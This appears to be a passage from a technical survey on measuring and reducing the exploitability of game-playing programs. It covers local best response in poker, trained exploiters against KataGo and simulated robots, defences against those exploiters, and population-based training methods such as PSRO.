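Against a bot that never folds, each extra chip that local best response (LBR) bets gains 2w − 1 chips on average, where w is its chance of winning. LBR therefore bets everything as soon as w exceeds 50%, without waiting for later cards that may turn a good hand into a bad one. With fold, call, pot-sized and all-in options, it won 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet from the start, 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds, and the full 50 when it could bet only in the last round. It won nothing when it could never bet.

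LBR also won more from the competition bots when it waited to bet. With all 56 bet sizes available from the first round, it won 619 mBB/h from Hyperborean 2013, compared with 5,062 mBB/h when it could only check or call in the first two rounds. An early bet can make the bot fold before it has put many chips at risk, while checking and calling lets the pot grow and gives LBR more actions from which to update the bot's range.

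Extra bet sizes can reduce LBR's winnings for the same reason. A new size may look best for the current action but spoil a better opportunity later. In the last two rounds, LBR won less from Slumbot with 56 sizes than with two. Timbers and colleagues point out that LBR sometimes did better with no bets than with 56 sizes. This happened against both versions of Hyperborean when LBR could use all 56 sizes from the first round. A true best response would never do worse with an extra option, because it could ignore that option.

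Giving LBR too few options can also hide an obvious weakness. Moravčík and colleagues' always-fold bot folds whenever it faces a bet and otherwise checks. When LBR could only fold or call, it won 250 mBB/h from this bot instead of 750. The bot lost half a big blind in one seat, but in the other it checked to the end and broke even on average.

LBR can lose to a bot with a known weakness. Against the bot that distinguished every hand, it lost 536 mBB/h when its only bets were pot-sized and all-in. An exact best response with the same options would have won 90. LBR probably lost because, when deciding whether to call, it assumes it will face no more bets. A test limited to these bets would have missed both the 90 mBB/h weakness and the much larger one that LBR found with other bets.

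Running LBR with several settings and keeping the highest result makes the test stronger. An opponent can also be trained instead of following a fixed rule. Timbers and colleagues compared LBR with an opponent that combined search with a neural network trained against the policy. Against a bot that always calls, LBR found 99% of the exploitability and the trained opponent found 69%. Against a bot that acts at random, LBR found 65% and the trained opponent found 99%. LBR did well against the calling bot because that bot plays exactly as LBR assumes.

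The paper's text describes this comparison as no-limit poker, but the caption labels it limit hold'em. The reported numbers support the caption, because a bot that always calls is exploitable for about 1.2 big blinds per hand in limit and 50 in the usual no-limit game. All the tested policies were trivial, so the comparison doesn't show which method would win more against a strong no-limit program.

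### DeepStack

DeepStack, Moravčík and colleagues' program, avoids most of the errors that LBR had found. Before each action, it solves the next part of the hand again instead of storing a complete strategy, and it uses neural networks to estimate the value of later rounds. It starts each time from the actual cards and pot, so it never has to translate an opponent's bet. In 2016 it played 44,852 hands against 33 professional players and won an average of 492 mBB/h. Correcting for luck gives 486, with a margin of error of 40.

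The researchers ran LBR against DeepStack with four sets of options. The table compares its winnings, in mBB/h, with the results for the bot that distinguishes every hand but knows few bets:

| LBR's options | Bot with few bets | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | −424 | −428 |
| Pot-sized bet or all-in, last two rounds | −536 | −383 |
| 56 bets, last two rounds | +2,403 | −775 |
| 56 bets, second round only | +1,008 | −602 |

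The first two rows provide little evidence about DeepStack, because in these settings LBR also lost to a bot with a severe weakness. The last two rows are more useful. With unusual bet sizes, LBR easily beat the other bot but failed against DeepStack, which is good evidence that DeepStack doesn't have the same translation problem. The last setting targeted the second betting round, where DeepStack depends most on its neural networks.

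DeepStack could still be highly exploitable in ways that LBR can't find. Moravčík and colleagues list the lower bound on its exploitability as zero, which means only that LBR didn't win. They write that the test does not prove DeepStack flawless, and that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search. The size of LBR's losses isn't evidence of low exploitability either. LBR lost more with 56 bet sizes than with two against the same DeepStack policy, though the uncertainty in the results is large.

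Moravčík and colleagues also proved a limit on the exploitability of an idealised DeepStack, but the proof doesn't cover the version that played. To act within seconds, that version considered only a few bet sizes. Changing which bets it considered made no clear difference to the LBR results: LBR lost 479 mBB/h with a smaller set and 406 with a larger one, each with a margin of error of more than 200. Lisý and Bowling also worked on DeepStack, so an attack by an independent group would have been useful evidence.

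### Later programs

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *OpenHoldem*, made LBR part of a standard set of tests for no-limit programs. They also released four programs of their own and played each against Slumbot for 100,000 hands:

| Program | Result against Slumbot (mBB/h) |
|---|---|
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | +111 |
| Reimplementation of DeepStack | +103 |
| Rules written by skilled players | +57 |
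| Solution of a simplified game | −20 |

The neural network trained for three days on one server, playing against the best of its own earlier versions. It chooses its actions directly, without searching during play. LBR lost to it by about 336 mBB/h over 40,000 hands. Li and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove the program flawless, but they attribute the result to low exploitability. That conclusion goes too far, because LBR also lost by 536 mBB/h to the bot whose strategy covered few bet sizes, then beat it by 2,403 mBB/h when LBR could use other sizes. The OpenHoldem analysis gives a single LBR result and doesn't list the bets that LBR could make.

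The OpenHoldem tests include a second attack, which trains a neural network as an exploiter. The exploiter could find weaknesses that appear only over several actions, which LBR tends to miss. Li and colleagues describe the method but report no results from it.

By 2026, researchers had also trained poker programs to exploit opponents without access to the opponents' action probabilities. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) presents a network trained to adjust its play using an opponent's previous hands. The network is based on AlphaHoldem, whose design is much the same as that of OpenHoldem's neural network. In Leduc poker, it won about 1.0 big blind per hand from a group of deliberately weak opponents, compared with about 0.5 for a version trained in the style of AlphaHoldem. In Kuhn poker, the figures were about 0.38 and 0.03. In Leduc, it also came out ahead against weak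 opponents that weren't used in its training.

These games are small enough to compute an exact best response, so Murgoci and colleagues could check how much of each opponent's weakness the network had found. The task is harder than LBR's in one respect, because the network has to infer how its opponent plays from the cards and bets it has seen. But the researchers hand-wrote the weak opponents with obvious faults, such as betting too often or folding too much. Success against them doesn't show that the same training would find a weakness in a no-limit program that beats LBR.

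## Training an opponent to exploit a fixed policy

Local best response (LBR) relies on rules of thumb about poker and looks only one action ahead. An exploiter trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, can search for weaknesses in almost any game. It can learn plans that take many moves, and the tester doesn't need to know in advance what the weakness looks like.

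### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Freeze the policy, including any search it does during play. The same network with a different search budget is a different policy, and so is a later checkpoint from the same training run.
2. Train an exploiter against it. The exploiter can take moves straight from its network or search ahead first.
3. Stop training, choose the best version of the exploiter, and play new games with it in both seats.
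4. Report the win rate with its margin of error, the computing used for training, and the exploiter's access to the policy.

Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, there are no draws, and the exploiter plays each seat equally often. If it wins a share w of its games, then

Exploitability ≥ 2w − 1

An exploiter that wins 973 of 1,000 games has a true win rate of roughly 96% to 98%, so the policy's exploitability is at least about 0.92. A win rate below 50% gives no useful bound, though the exploiter may still reveal a particular mistake.

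The exploiter's level of access to the policy makes a large difference. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) gave their exploiters black-box access, which means the exploiters saw only the actions that the policy took in play. Wang and colleagues allowed gray-box access in their attack on KataGo, so the exploiter could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. An attacker with the weights could also calculate which changes in the input would affect the policy most.

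An exploiter that starts from random play may explore unusual strategies, but it loses almost every game to a strong policy, so a reward for winning gives it little to learn from. Testers can start it against weaker versions of the policy. They can also train its network to predict other things, such as which player will own each point on a Go board, so that it learns from defeats. Results also vary with the random seed, so Gleave and colleagues trained five exploiters from different seeds against each policy and kept the best. The best exploiter's result is a valid lower bound on exploitability if it is measured in new games.

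### Learning an approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues developed a general version of LBR. It also calculates exact probabilities for the opponent's hidden cards, but it looks many moves ahead and uses a neural network to estimate how the game will end. On each of its turns, the exploiter repeats three steps many times:

1. It draws the hidden information at random, using the exact probabilities given the policy and the play so far.
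2. It plays the game forward in simulation. Its own moves follow a rule that favours promising moves and moves it has rarely tried, while the opponent's moves come from the tested policy.
3. When it reaches a new situation, its network estimates the final result. The exploiter uses this estimate to update the average value of each move that led there.

The exploiter chooses a move according to how often its search tried each one. Its network trains to predict game results and the search's choices, so the network and the search improve each other. If the fixed policy is slow to run, the exploiter can search with an imitation of it. The lower bound on exploitability remains valid as long as the final games are against the real policy.

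Exact calculations for simple policies show how much of the true exploitability this method finds. For limit hold'em, halving the reported NashConv gives these figures in mBB/h:

| Policy | True exploitability | Found by trained exploiter | Found by LBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Always calls | 1,165 | 1,135 | 1,155 |
| Acts at random | 4,400 | 3,980 | 2,845 |

These results come from the 2022 version of the study. The 2020 version, which gave the percentages in the previous section, reported that the trained exploiter achieved only 69% of the always-call policy's exploitability, compared with 97% here. For the random policy, the figure fell from 99% in 2020 to 90% in 2022. The two policies are too simple to have changed, so the differences must come from how the researchers trained or measured the exploiter.

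Timbers and colleagues also tested the method against less trivial policies. They ran CFR+ for only ten rounds, which left its policies exploitable, on small versions of Goofspiel (a bidding card game) and Scotland Yard (a chase across a map). The exploiter found about 95% or more of the true value in both games.

Strong programs in large games are a harder test. Against a reconstruction of the no-limit poker program Slumbot, the trained exploiter won 1,259 mBB/h when it could fold, call, bet the size of the pot or go all-in. With the same options, LBR had won 4,020 mBB/h from the original Slumbot by waiting until the last two rounds to bet. If the reconstruction is accurate, the trained exploiter found less than a third of a weakness that a simple rule had already exposed. The trained exploiter also used far more computing, with roughly 128 of Google's TPU chips playing the training games.

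Timbers and colleagues also attacked two Go programs trained with DeepMind's AlphaZero method, which combines self-play and search. The programs differed in how they learned to judge positions, and one beat the other in about 77% of games. The exploiter won roughly 40% of its games against the stronger program and 20% against the weaker one. Both win rates are below 50%, so neither gives a lower bound on exploitability above zero. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the weaker program was less exploitable, but the results suggest only that it was harder for this exploiter to beat.

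A different training schedule exposed a serious weakness that the first attack had missed. The exploiter first played against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues report that this raised its win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same learning curves as showing a win rate of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations.

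### The effort needed to find an exploit

An opponent that finds one winning line for each colour against a deterministic chess or Go program can win every game by repeating those lines, so the program is as exploitable as one that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore also use the exploiter's learning curve, which shows how hard the weakness was to find.

In Leduc poker, a policy that always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a policy from seven rounds of CFR+ has almost the same exploitability, 1.01. The learning curves show that the CFR+ policy was still harder to exploit. This makes sense because an exploiter can beat the folding policy just by betting, but to beat the CFR+ policy it has to learn what to do with different cards and bets.

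*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways to judge how well a policy resists exploitation: whether an opponent can make it blunder in ways a human would not, how much compute an attacker needs to train a winning exploiter, and how well the policy can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer during play.

The compute used in a successful attack is only an upper limit on the compute needed. If an exploiter succeeds after 2,000 days of training on one graphics processor (2,000 GPU-days), a better method might need far fewer. An attacker who starts with an exploiter for a similar policy may also save much of the work. A compute figure therefore means little unless the tester also reports the method, the starting point and the attacker's access to the policy.

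### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that other researchers had trained for contests between simulated robots. Those policies had trained through self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each exploiter trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. It received a reward only at the end of each contest, positive for a win and negative for a loss or tie.

In the contest You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The original blocker succeeded in 47% of contests and the exploiter in 86%, although the exploiter only lay on the ground in a contorted position. The runner fell over without touching it.

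Nobody knows the value of this game, and the two seats have different tasks, so the formula 2w − 1 doesn't apply. But replacing the original blocker with the exploiter raises the blocker's average payoff from 0.47 − 0.53 = −0.06 to 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. The original pair therefore has a NashConv of at least 0.78 and an exploitability of at least 0.39, apart from sampling error, so self-play had not brought it close to an equilibrium.

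To find out how the exploiter won, Gleave and colleagues hid its position from the runner and showed a typical starting position instead. The blinded runner won 99% of its contests against the exploiter but lost 78% of its contests against the original blocker. The exploiter was therefore winning because of how the runner's network responded to its posture. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so unusual behaviour alone wasn't enough.

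The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a robot loses if it falls. The exploiter learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and one of the three humanoid opponents fell over in 88% of contests while trying to tackle it. The exploiter won 62% and 45% of contests against the other two, less than the best ordinary opponent did, and it did badly against four-legged robots.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that a policy is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of what it observes. Describing the joint positions of a humanoid opponent takes 24 numbers, compared with 15 for a four-legged one. Two body types are too few to establish their claim. Four-legged robots may be harder to topple, or the search may have missed a weakness.

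Retraining the runner against the exploiter cut the exploiter's win rate to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new exploiter against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first. This time it won by tripping the runner, which suggests that retraining corrected the original confusion but left other weaknesses.

### The attack on KataGo

The robots were clumsy, so their weaknesses might have reflected generally poor play. Wang and colleagues instead attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo's network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a tree search uses both to choose a move. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

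The exploiter used a network and search similar to KataGo's, with two main changes. It learned only from its own moves, since it was trying to beat KataGo, not imitate it. During search, it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network instead of assuming that KataGo would play like the exploiter. This is inaccurate because it ignores KataGo's own search, but modelling that search exactly would have multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

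KataGo's developers publish its whole training history, so the exploiter could start against an early, weak version. The exploiter moved on to a later version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. After it reached the latest version, Wang and colleagues gradually increased KataGo's search. An attacker facing a closed program would lack these easier opponents.

The first exploiter won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the strict scoring rules used for computer Go. After 20.4 GPU-days of training, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games.

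They repeated the attack on the patched program, and this exploiter found a mistake in the play itself. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The exploiter took about 2,223 GPU-days to train, or 14% of KataGo's training budget. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

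| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, because only 50 games were played. Search therefore makes the weakness harder to exploit but doesn't remove it. Rubin's results with ByteRL followed the same pattern.

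A better Go player would also beat KataGo, so Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that the exploiter was using a specific weakness. Its training took a fraction of the compute used to train KataGo, and human amateurs could beat it. Giving it more than 600 visits per move didn't improve its results, which suggests that its success didn't depend on searching many moves ahead.

Go programs other than KataGo share the weakness. Without further training, the exploiter won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are too low to bound the exploitability of either program, but surprisingly high for a player that loses to amateurs.

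Finding the weakness took thousands of GPU-days, but a Go expert on the research team learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help by studying the exploiter's games. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine free stones, normally an overwhelming advantage. Other people have since used the same approach against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

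### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, a new version using 32 visits per move won all 50 games against the original exploiter. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved KataGo. The retrained exploiter won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. Both rates are below 50%, so neither gives a positive lower bound on exploitability, but the wins still came from a ring, the weakness that the new training positions were meant to correct.

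Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other defences. The table gives some of their main results:

| Program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | Ring, new exploiter | 512 | 81% |
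| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | Ring, ninth-round exploiter | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was new. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could recapture one, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. This saves a group of the exploiter's stones that was effectively lost. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues found the attack by starting from an early version of the ring exploiter instead of the finished one, which left more room for exploration. Training the attack took about 6% as much computing as training KataGo, but the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

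KataGo's developer added positions from these attacks to its training in February 2024. The May 2024 version still lost most of its games to a new exploiter that used a larger, more oblong ring.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues took the 2022 version of KataGo and alternated between training it against the latest exploiter and training the exploiter against the improved program. With enough search, each new version of KataGo beat the exploiter it had just trained against in more than 95% of games, but new exploiters could still beat it. The exploiter with an 81% win rate used less than 5% of the program's training budget, and the ninth-round exploiter used 26%.

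The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of games to an exploiter adapted from the original. The original exploiter, with no further training, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

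So the convolutional design can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that builds these positions on purpose. That is plausible, but they didn't test a strong program trained without self-play, and they acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem.

In the nine-round experiment, training the exploiters took 18 times as much compute as training defences against them. But training KataGo against one ring attack did not reliably protect it from slightly different ones, even though humans find the variants about equally easy to defend against.

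### Exploiters in Liar's Poker

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained exploiters against Solly, a program that plays a small version of Liar's Poker. Each player holds three hidden digits, each from 1 to 3. Players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all hands, and each must either raise the last bid or challenge it. Solly learned through self-play with R-NaD, and its results over 100 hands against experienced human players were too close to even to show who was better.

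In the two-player game, the exploiter won 12 units per 100 hands over 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 3. If the exploiter played each seat equally often, the best estimate of the lower bound on Solly's exploitability is 0.12 units per hand, and the true exploitability is probably at least 0.06. Human experts averaged 4 units per 100 hands against Solly, but with a standard error of 10, that result is uninformative.

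For the three-player game, Dewey and colleagues trained a separate exploiter for each seat, with two copies of Solly as its opponents. Against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, the exploiters won about 1.0 unit per round, out of a possible 2. Against later versions, they won about 0.25. Dewey and colleagues interpret this as Solly becoming less exploitable, but note that a better exploiter might win more.

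An exploiter with layers four times as large did no better, so the original network was probably not too small. But the larger exploiter used the same learning algorithm and could have missed the same weaknesses. A better-trained Solly may have subtler faults that take a different method or more than the exploiters' one million steps to find.

### When the search stalls

In the nine-round KataGo experiment, training sometimes missed a strong exploit that existed, which made the targeted version look more secure than others. The exploiters from rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the versions they had trained to beat, but the ninth-round exploiter beat every version from the experiment, even when those versions searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier exploiters had become stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to a strategy improves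 it even though a much better strategy exists.

The learning curve of the new exploiter that attacked the final version is even more misleading. After 500 GPU-days, this exploiter was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original ring exploiter had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, however, its win rate levelled off at only 4% after 1,401 GPU-days. The ninth-round exploiter won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536 visits, 16 times as much search, so a tester who had only the new exploiter's curve might wrongly conclude that 4,096 visits made the program nearly safe.

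The defensive training made a successful attack harder to find. The original exploiter had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high visits, while two new exploiters with different starting points stalled against the defended version. However, the ninth-round exploiter shows that the weakness was still there.

A tester whose exploiter stalls can check the search in several ways:

- Run the same training against a policy with a known weakness of similar difficulty. If the exploiter misses that weakness too, its failure against the tested policy is weak evidence. Simple policies such as always calling are useful for finding bugs, but they are too easy to serve as the only check.
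- Start new exploiters from different points, including random play and exploiters that beat related policies.
- Begin with weaker versions of the policy or less search. In the AlphaZero experiment, this change turned an apparent failure into a clear success.
- Try a different kind of attack. LBR won more than three times as much from Slumbot as the trained exploiter won from its reconstruction, despite having no ability to learn.

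## Training against a growing population of opponents

Retraining a policy against one exploiter can leave it vulnerable to another, as happened with the simulated robots and KataGo. Population methods keep earlier opponents and train each new policy against a mixture of them, so fixing one weakness is less likely to bring back an old one.

### Why self-play can go in circles

In plain self-play, a policy trains against its own latest version. If each new version is a best response to the last, a player that starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version wins every game against the one before, so training appears to make steady progress while exploitability stays at 1. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, point out that this process can't settle in any game without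 a pure equilibrium, because each best response is pure. Self-play can avoid the problem by changing the policy gradually and adding a bonus for remaining random. This probably helped the simple policy-gradient methods in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison.

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, computes each best response against an even mixture of all earlier versions. Starting from rock, the first best response is paper. The best response to half rock and half paper is paper again. Scissors does equally well only when the mixture reaches one third rock and two thirds paper. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. According to Zhang and Sandholm, how quickly it converges is one of the oldest open problems in game theory.

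### The double oracle method

In 2003, McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double oracle method, which responds to an equilibrium of the strategies found so far. Each round has four steps:

1. Fill in the payoff matrix for the strategies in the pool.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of that matrix.
3. Compute each player's best response to the equilibrium, choosing from every strategy in the full game.
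4. If neither best response gains anything, stop. Otherwise, add the new strategies to the pool and repeat.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock alone, the method takes three rounds:

| Round | Pool | Equilibrium of the pool | Exploitability | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | 1 | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | 1 | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | 0 | None gains |

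In the second round, the pool contains only rock and paper. Paper wins every game against rock, so it gets all the weight. The pool looks settled because the matrix has no entry in which paper loses, and only a search outside the pool can find scissors.

With exact best responses, the method always reaches an equilibrium of a finite game. No strategy already in the pool gains against the pool's equilibrium, so any best response that gains must be new. There are finitely many pure strategies, so the pool must eventually stop growing. When the best responses no longer gain, no strategy in the full game does, so the pool's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game and has zero exploitability.

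### Learning the best responses

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced in 2017, extend this method to games too large for exact best responses. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes three changes. The new policy may be an approximate best response, usually found by reinforcement learning. The payoff matrix is estimated from simulated matches. The new policy can train against any mixture of the pool, not only an equilibrium.

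During training, the program draws an opponent from the mixture at the start of each game. The policies in the pool stay fixed, so this is still a one-player problem.

The guarantee now depends on how well the training works. If every learned response came within ε of the best possible result, the payoffs were exact, and no response gained anything, the mixture's exploitability would be at most ε. But ε isn't known for a reinforcement learning run. Bighashdel and colleagues give a weaker condition. In a finite game, PSRO with the pool's equilibrium still converges, given enough rounds, if training always has some chance of finding a strategy that gains. This doesn't bound the mixture's exploitability if training ends after 50 rounds.

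### Which mixture to train against

The pool's equilibrium can be a poor training opponent early on, when the pool is small and unrepresentative of the game. A new policy may learn to beat that mixture without learning anything useful against other opponents. It also never trains against members with zero weight in the equilibrium, so it may lose to them. Bighashdel and colleagues call this overfitting. Some versions of PSRO try to prevent it by giving every member a minimum probability, by blending the equilibrium with an even mixture, or by including the mixtures from earlier rounds.

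Exploitability can also rise from one round to the next, even with exact best responses. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies. The following payoffs reproduce its figures: B beats A by 1, C beats B by 2, and A and C tie. When the population contains only A, exploitability is 1. The best response, B, is added and takes all the weight because it beats A. But B loses to C by 2, so exploitability doubles to 2. A designer who ran out of time here would have done better to keep A.

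Anytime PSRO uses the mixture of pool strategies that is least exploitable in the full game, where opponents can also play strategies outside the pool. In the example, this mixture plays A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. B and C each win 2/3 from it on average, so exploitability falls from 1 to 2/3. In the second round of rock-paper-scissors, the method would play rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3, for an exploitability of 1/3, compared with 1 for paper alone.

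With exact calculations, exploitability can't rise under this rule. Adding a strategy to the pool leaves all the old mixtures available, so the best worst-case result can't get worse. In large games, Anytime PSRO trains an opponent against the mixture while adjusting the mixture against that opponent. This version doesn't guarantee that exploitability won't rise, though McAleer and colleagues found that it tended not to in practice.

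Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, compared several of these rules in Goofspiel, the bidding card game, with 13 cards. They measured population exploitability, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the pool can achieve. Every method had the same number of training steps, and the figures are averages over four runs:

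| Method | After 38.4 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO, pool's equilibrium | 0.411 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, alpha-rank mixture | 0.292 | 0.178 |
| PSRO, even mixture | 0.369 | 0.230 |
| PSRO, minimum probability for each member | 0.569 | 0.366 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Diversity bonus, pool's equilibrium | 0.494 | 0.211 |
| Diversity bonus, even mixture | 0.341 | 0.149 |
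| Global PSRO | 0.160 | 0.046 |

Anytime PSRO was well ahead of standard PSRO early on, but the difference disappeared by the end. The minimum-probability rule, which was meant to prevent overfitting, did worst. Population exploitability makes standard PSRO look better because it uses the pool's best mixture, and the equilibrium mixture that PSRO produces may be more exploitable.

The two rows with a diversity bonus use PSD-PSRO, which rewards a new policy for acting differently from the policies already in the pool. The bonus lowered the final figure for the even mixture, but not for the pool's equilibrium. A policy can play differently without posing any new problem for its opponents, for instance by making different blunders. A more relevant test is whether some mixture of the existing policies already gets the same result as the new policy against every opponent. If so, the new policy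 adds nothing.

### Choosing policies by their effect on the pool

Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose Global PSRO, which tests new policies before adding them to the pool. It trains several candidates, one against a standard mixture such as the pool's equilibrium and the others against random mixtures. For each candidate, it then estimates how exploitable the pool's best mixture would be if that candidate joined. It adds the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained while making that estimate. A single neural network represents all the candidates, which reduces the computation needed.

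Its final figure of 0.046 is about a quarter of standard PSRO's. The best of the other methods tested, which also stores the whole pool in one network, reached 0.132. When Zhang and colleagues picked a candidate at random instead of by its estimated effect, most of the benefit disappeared, which suggests selection matters more than the extra candidates.

The size of the gain in 13-card Goofspiel is less certain than it appears in the table. Exact calculation would have taken too much computing, so the figures come from trained opponents, which may miss weaknesses. Global PSRO also selects its policies with a smaller version of the same procedure, so both selection and testing could miss the same weaknesses. However, Global PSRO also had the lowest population exploitability in Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, where exact calculation is easier, though standard PSRO did slightly better in the tiny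 game of Kuhn poker.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that for every rule based only on the pool's payoff matrix, there is a symmetric game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every pure strategy. In some of these games, a rule that used the full payoffs could finish in a few rounds. Such a rule is impractical, since anyone who knew the full payoffs could solve the game directly, but the result shows why information from outside the pool can help.

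These comparisons cover only population methods. In Rudolph and colleagues' 2025 study, PSRO did badly in most games, and tuned policy-gradient methods did better. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Global PSRO against those methods.

### The cost of each round

The payoff matrix takes more computation to fill as the pool grows. If each player has k policies and each adds one more, the matrix gains 2k + 1 cells. After 50 rounds of adding one policy per player, it has 2,500 cells.

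Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2022), in *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, describe the usual method, which plays a fixed number of matches for each cell and averages the results. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1, and the policies are evenly matched, 100 matches give a margin of error (two standard errors) of about 0.2. Reducing the margin to 0.02 takes 10,000 matches per cell, or 25 million for 2,500 cells. As with Nash averaging, small errors can greatly change the equilibrium, and therefore the opponents the next policy trains against.

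Konicki and colleagues reduce the error by recording each match's chance events and visible actions as well as its final payoff. Matches between different pairs of policies can then contribute to the same estimates. In their tests on three small games, this gave more accurate payoff estimates from the same number of matches.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, do without the payoff matrix. They train a new policy while shifting the opponent's mixture towards the pool members that do best against that policy, so they need no separate matches to measure payoffs. They report that this was 50 times faster and needed a tenth of the data, with exploitability similar to that of earlier versions of PSRO in Kuhn and Leduc poker. Both games are tiny, so the savings may differ in larger ones.

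Training the best responses also takes many games, because PSRO normally runs a separate set for each player. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) uses one set to train every player, which halves the number of training games when there are two players. The simplest version stalled in Leduc poker, because games between the current mixtures rarely reached the situations that a best response would bring about.

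The most successful remedy replaced some of the players' moves with moves from the best responses still in training. This brought NashConv in Leduc close to that of standard PSRO while using half as many training games. When the players also trained separately in every tenth round, the results matched standard PSRO. These results are averages over only three random seeds.

If a fraction δ of the play comes from exploration and each response is within ε of optimal, the method guarantees that the final mixture is an equilibrium to within ε + 2Rδ, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. The best results came with δ at 0.5, which makes the bound ε + R. That bound is uninformative because no player can ever gain more than R by changing strategy.

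### Deploying the mixture or one member

A PSRO run ends with a pool of policies and a probability for each. To deploy the mixture, a program draws one policy before each game and uses it until the game ends. Drawing a new policy at every decision would produce a different strategy, which might not have the same exploitability. Keeping the same policy for many games is also risky, since an opponent could identify it.

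Deploying a single member of the mixture is simpler and needs only one network, but it can lose all the protection the mixture provides. In rock-paper-scissors, the final mixture has an exploitability of 0, while each member has an exploitability of 1.

In a symmetric game, the mixture's exploitability is never higher than the weighted average of its members' exploitabilities, because a best response to the mixture has to use one strategy against all of them, while a best response to a known member can target that member's mistakes. One member may be less exploitable than the mixture, but a designer can't assume so without testing it separately. PSRO trains each member to beat one particular mixture and doesn't reward it for being hard to exploit on its own.

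### Games that need exponentially many rounds

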